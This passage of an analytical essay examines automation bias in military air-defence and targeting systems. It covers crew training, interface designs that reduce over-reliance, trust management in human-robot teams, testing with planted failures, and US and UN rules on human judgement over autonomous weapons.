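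CSET concludes that an organisation's policies can make its crews prone to automation bias. That is probably right, but comparing Patriot and Aegis crews doesn't isolate the effect of policy, because the machines differ too. Hawley explains that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s missile-defence system meant for nuclear war, when almost any risk of a wrong shot would have been acceptable. The mode is mostly all-or-nothing and gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement. An Aegis crew can switch on separate sets of automatic rules, such as one that sends IFF queries only within a chosen area. Navy crews may have kept more control partly because Aegis gave them more ways to exercise it.

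The *Vincennes* shootdown is better evidence that several trained people can share the same misreading than that people distrust a machine that is right, which is how CSET treats it. CSET's interpretation rests on the mistaken claim that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian. The Navy had 36 years to learn from the shootdown, but in 2024 the *Gettysburg* still fired on returning American jets after an IFF fault.

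A Navy training manual from 1991, which CSET quotes, shows how a sceptical crew can end up firing at a friend. Sailors were to bear in mind that IFF might be malfunctioning and, if a contact gave no reply, to get as many air units onto it as possible. But if time was short, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that doubts its equipment and a crew that trusts it would then take the same shot. (Nothing shows that the *Gettysburg*'s crew was following this manual.)

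### Deeper expertise

Hawley proposes giving crews much more experience of the machine's mistakes. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army instead relied more on automatic mode while cutting its crews' experience and training. Hawley had described the danger in a 1992 paper, and he recalls that a member of the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

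The Army then accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to decisions to fire, and taught trainees to query the system about how it had classified a track. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were still not much longer, and that soldiers left the job before they became really proficient.

He wants training built around "tough cases", such as ambiguous tracks that no drill covers. Crews would learn when to trust the software and when to check it, which is close to what Lee and See mean by resolution. A crew that knows only the standard drill is "brittle" like the software, because neither can handle a situation that nobody planned for. In tests of Patriot software upgrades, mistakes like those of 2003 still happened, especially when events didn't go as expected.

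This judgement deserves weight because it comes from someone who spent 35 years around the system, but nobody has compared crews trained his way with crews trained the old way. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did, though their training may not be the reason. The remedy also takes months of instruction, and the Army would have to keep people in one post for longer than its personnel system normally does.

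Hawley also thinks training has limits. The general who asked for his study described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Training on tough cases should help with the minute of panic, but Hawley doubts that people can stay vigilant through the boredom, however well they are trained. He also notes that the extreme situations in which a person most needs to step in are hard to simulate.

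### What a display can do

A better display is cheaper than a longer training course, and an army can install it everywhere at once. Researchers have also tested displays in controlled experiments, although mostly with civilians under no threat.

#### Judging before seeing the advice

Someone who identifies an aircraft before seeing the software's answer will notice when the two disagree. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach and two related ones with 199 people choosing substitutes for high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals. Participants decided before seeing the AI's suggestion in one design, had to wait for it in another, and saw it only if they asked in the third. As a group, these designs significantly reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with displays that simply showed the suggestion with an explanation.

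Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an army that chose software based on users' preferences might choose one that reduces it less. The tested designs also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than they helped people who don't.

Making a judgment before seeing the software's advice does not always prevent over-trust, as Holbrook's drone-strike experiments showed. It also uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. This is less of a problem for a team planning strikes on fixed sites than for soldiers with fifteen seconds to decide.

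A cheaper version would hide the software's answer in a random sample of cases. Suppose an airfield crew judges 50 of every 1,000 tracks this way, and is right 90% of the time. If the software is right 98% of the time and the two make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on about 6 of the 50. If the software's accuracy falls to 70%, they will disagree on about 17. The crew would get a clear warning that something had changed, which is what the relaxed crew in the earlier model lacked. (Fog that misled both in the same way would weaken the warning.)

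#### Showing uncertainty

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports that showing people how sure the software was helped them match their trust to each case, but did not improve their final decisions. One likely reason is that the participants knew little that the software didn't, so noticing a doubtful case didn't help them solve it. A soldier who sees a confidence score of 55% also needs a way to check the case, such as another radar or somebody to call.

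A displayed confidence score takes almost no time to read, but it has to be accurate. Displaying the Air Force missile detector's mistaken 90% confidence would have made over-trust worse.

#### Explaining the advice

Explanations meant to reduce misplaced trust in an AI can increase it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

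This tends to happen when an explanation is easy to believe and hard to check. Suppose the software marks a vehicle as a rocket launcher and highlights a long tube on its roof. The tube seems like good evidence, but it may be a drainpipe, and the highlight doesn't help the analyst find out. If the software reported that its only image of a building was ten years old, a reviewer could confirm that in seconds and would know to ask for a newer one.

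*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) supports this distinction. In its five studies, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. The same condition may determine whether the explanations in the Israeli experiment improved decisions or only made people approve more strikes.

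*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence had no significant effect. An average over such different tasks can hide designs that work, but this result counts against assuming that adding an explanation to a targeting screen will solve the problem.

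#### Forcing a check

Alerts are the weakest way to make somebody check, because people can ignore them. CSET reports that the driver in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and made the alerts more prominent. Four months later the US regulator opened an investigation that covered that update. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders likewise bypassed the warnings about old data before the war with Iran.

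A stronger prompt would block approval until the reviewer supplied something from outside the target file, such as the date of the newest satellite image. If each check took 30 seconds, 20 reviewers sharing 1,000 targets would each spend about 25 more minutes. That seems a small amount of extra work to catch a school that had been on the wrong list for a decade. But reviewers might type dates without thinking about them, like Bainbridge's operators who wrote down numbers without taking them in. An air-defence crew in a mass attack couldn't use such a prompt.

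### Managing trust during a mission

Training and display design set a person's trust before a mission, but a robot may become less reliable during it. Much research on human-robot teams is about how a robot can repair trust after a mistake, for example by apologising. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes tracking trust continuously and keeping it sufficient for the task. The paper calls this *satisficing* trust, from the economics term for settling on an option that is good enough.

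Before the mission, the team would learn how the robot makes decisions and where it may fail, and agree when control should pass back to a person. During the mission, software would estimate trust from signs such as how often people override the robot, how close they stand to it and how quickly they respond. Each robot would separately estimate how much its teammates trusted it and how much it could rely on them. It might explain itself if trust was too low for the next task, and would try to lower people's trust if its abilities no longer suited the task.

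The team could also change the task so that it needed less trust. Webb and Hunt give the example of an unreliable drone near civilians, which the agreed rules would put under more human control. The team could leave a slow rover to map an empty building alone. A robot that had to choose between watching a target building and helping a civilian leave would pass the decision to a person.

Webb and Hunt present this as an outline, and nobody has shown that the whole loop works. They tried one possible measure of trust in an experiment with 22 people, each working with two wheeled robots in a space of about 200 square metres. They deliberately interrupted communication with the robots, and one participant said afterwards, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Participants reported their trust before and after, and the change correlated with how closely their movements matched those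 of the robot they had used most.

The experiment measured trust in a small group and didn't test whether a robot could correct it. The signs of trust are also ambiguous, because an operator who rarely overrides a robot may trust it or may be too busy to look at it. A system designed to keep people cooperating could do harm if it raised their trust in an unreliable robot. The estimate of trust therefore has to be compared with a separate measure of the robot's reliability, which is hard to get during a mission, particularly under jamming. If the trust measurement worked, it would take little of the operators' attention, since Webb and Hunt rule out interrupting them with questions.

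### Testing the whole team

Tests can find failures in how a crew and its machine work together, but only if the tests include the conditions that cause those failures. A test with a rested crew, a contractor on hand to help and an enemy that follows a script will make almost any system look safer than it is. The US directive on autonomous weapons already requires systems to work in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries.

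Rare failures are the hardest condition to reproduce in a trial. If software gives wrong advice once in 1,000 recommendations, a trial of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no wrong advice, so testers have to plant some. But if they plant it often, the crew will learn to expect it and stay alert, as people did in the experiments where a machine's reliability kept changing. Testers should therefore give each crew a long stretch of good advice before planting a single failure, preferably late in a night shift.

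Testing crews with planted failures gets expensive because a precise estimate of how often they miss them requires many crews. If 30 crews each face one planted failure and 9 miss it, the best estimate of the miss rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. That estimate is still far more informative than the software's accuracy, which doesn't measure what the crew would do.

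The opposing team also needs freedom to learn. DARPA's engineers discovered what their detector missed because the Marines were allowed to invent their own tricks. If the opposing team can watch the system for a day and then try decoys, jamming or a new approach, the exercise will show how quickly the crew notices that the machine has become less reliable. Comparing the first day with the last would measure this.

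Besides measuring the machine's accuracy, testers should count how often the crew accepts wrong advice and how often it rejects correct advice. They should also time how long people take to notice a failure and to take over. They should pause the trial now and then to ask the crew what mode the system is in and what it will do next, which would expose misreadings that happened to do no damage. Testers also need to score the crew without the machine and the machine without the crew to know whether the team does better than either alone.

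Hawley complains that the Pentagon leaves most serious evaluation until development is nearly complete, when there is rarely time or money to redesign anything. He would have expert operators try prototypes much earlier. Programme managers have an obvious reason to resist, because they answer for schedules and budgets, but changing a confusing display is cheaper on a prototype than on a system the whole army has learned to use.

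### What the rules require

No international treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons, and the US rules leave a great deal to commanders.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Just Security explains that nobody has formally defined the phrase, and that in 2016 US diplomats told the UN it was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reports that under the original version, a proposed autonomous weapon had to pass a rigorous senior review or qualify for an exemption. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 without changing its core, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

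The directive deals with misreading more directly than with over-trust. It calls for displays that show the system's status and that trained operators can readily understand, which should reduce mode confusion. But an operator could still believe a clear display that was wrong.

In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered. The vague wording leaves it unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks nearby, or whether the commander's judgement about the formation still covers them.

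In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) dates the order to 5 June, so the deadline fell on 3 September. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met it, and the latest version whose contents are known is from 2023.

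A staff officer could cite the revised US targeting doctrine in support of either a slower review or none. The Bloomberg report carried by NDTV quotes a passage saying that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Russian summary of the same report, Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, adds that the doctrine also includes an instruction to avoid depending too heavily on AI output without human control.

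**The 2023 Political Declaration.** The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. It is unusual in naming automation bias. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of that bias, and to test such systems rigorously throughout their service. But the declaration is voluntary and sets no standard for how much training is enough, so a state could endorse it and still rely on rote drills.

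On 21 November 2026, a five-day UN review conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. The parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on these weapons. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal force, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

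Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A single objection can block a measure because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. So far, the talks do not require any army to address human judgement or automation bias. In 2019 the parties endorsed non-binding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

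The Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. A ban on unpredictable weapons would be easier to apply to a machine than to a team, because a launcher could behave exactly as its makers specified in every test and still surprise its crew.

#### Approval without judgement

A rule that a person must approve each strike may change very little. Hawley writes that air-defence systems operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. Officials claimed to meet it even when control meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

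Defenders of required approval can reply that it still settles who is responsible. If an officer has to approve a strike, investigators know whom to question. The officer knows this too, and so has a reason to look more carefully and sometimes to refuse. Without that step, the programmers, the analysts and the commander could each blame somebody else.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because it is fair to hold people responsible only for decisions they had the means to make. If Hawley is right about the crews' training, the reprimand that the Army's board recommended after the F/A-18 shootdown looks unfair by that standard. Blaming the last person to touch the controls can also protect those who set the pace, cut the training or bought the display.

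Records could show which approvals involved any judgement. If 10% of the software's recommendations are wrong and a careful reviewer catches 70% of those errors, that reviewer should correctly reject about 70 of every 1,000 recommendations. A reviewer who has rejected only three is probably not checking. If a commander sees such a low number and still gives the reviewer the same 72 seconds per target, the commander bears much of the responsibility for the next mistake.
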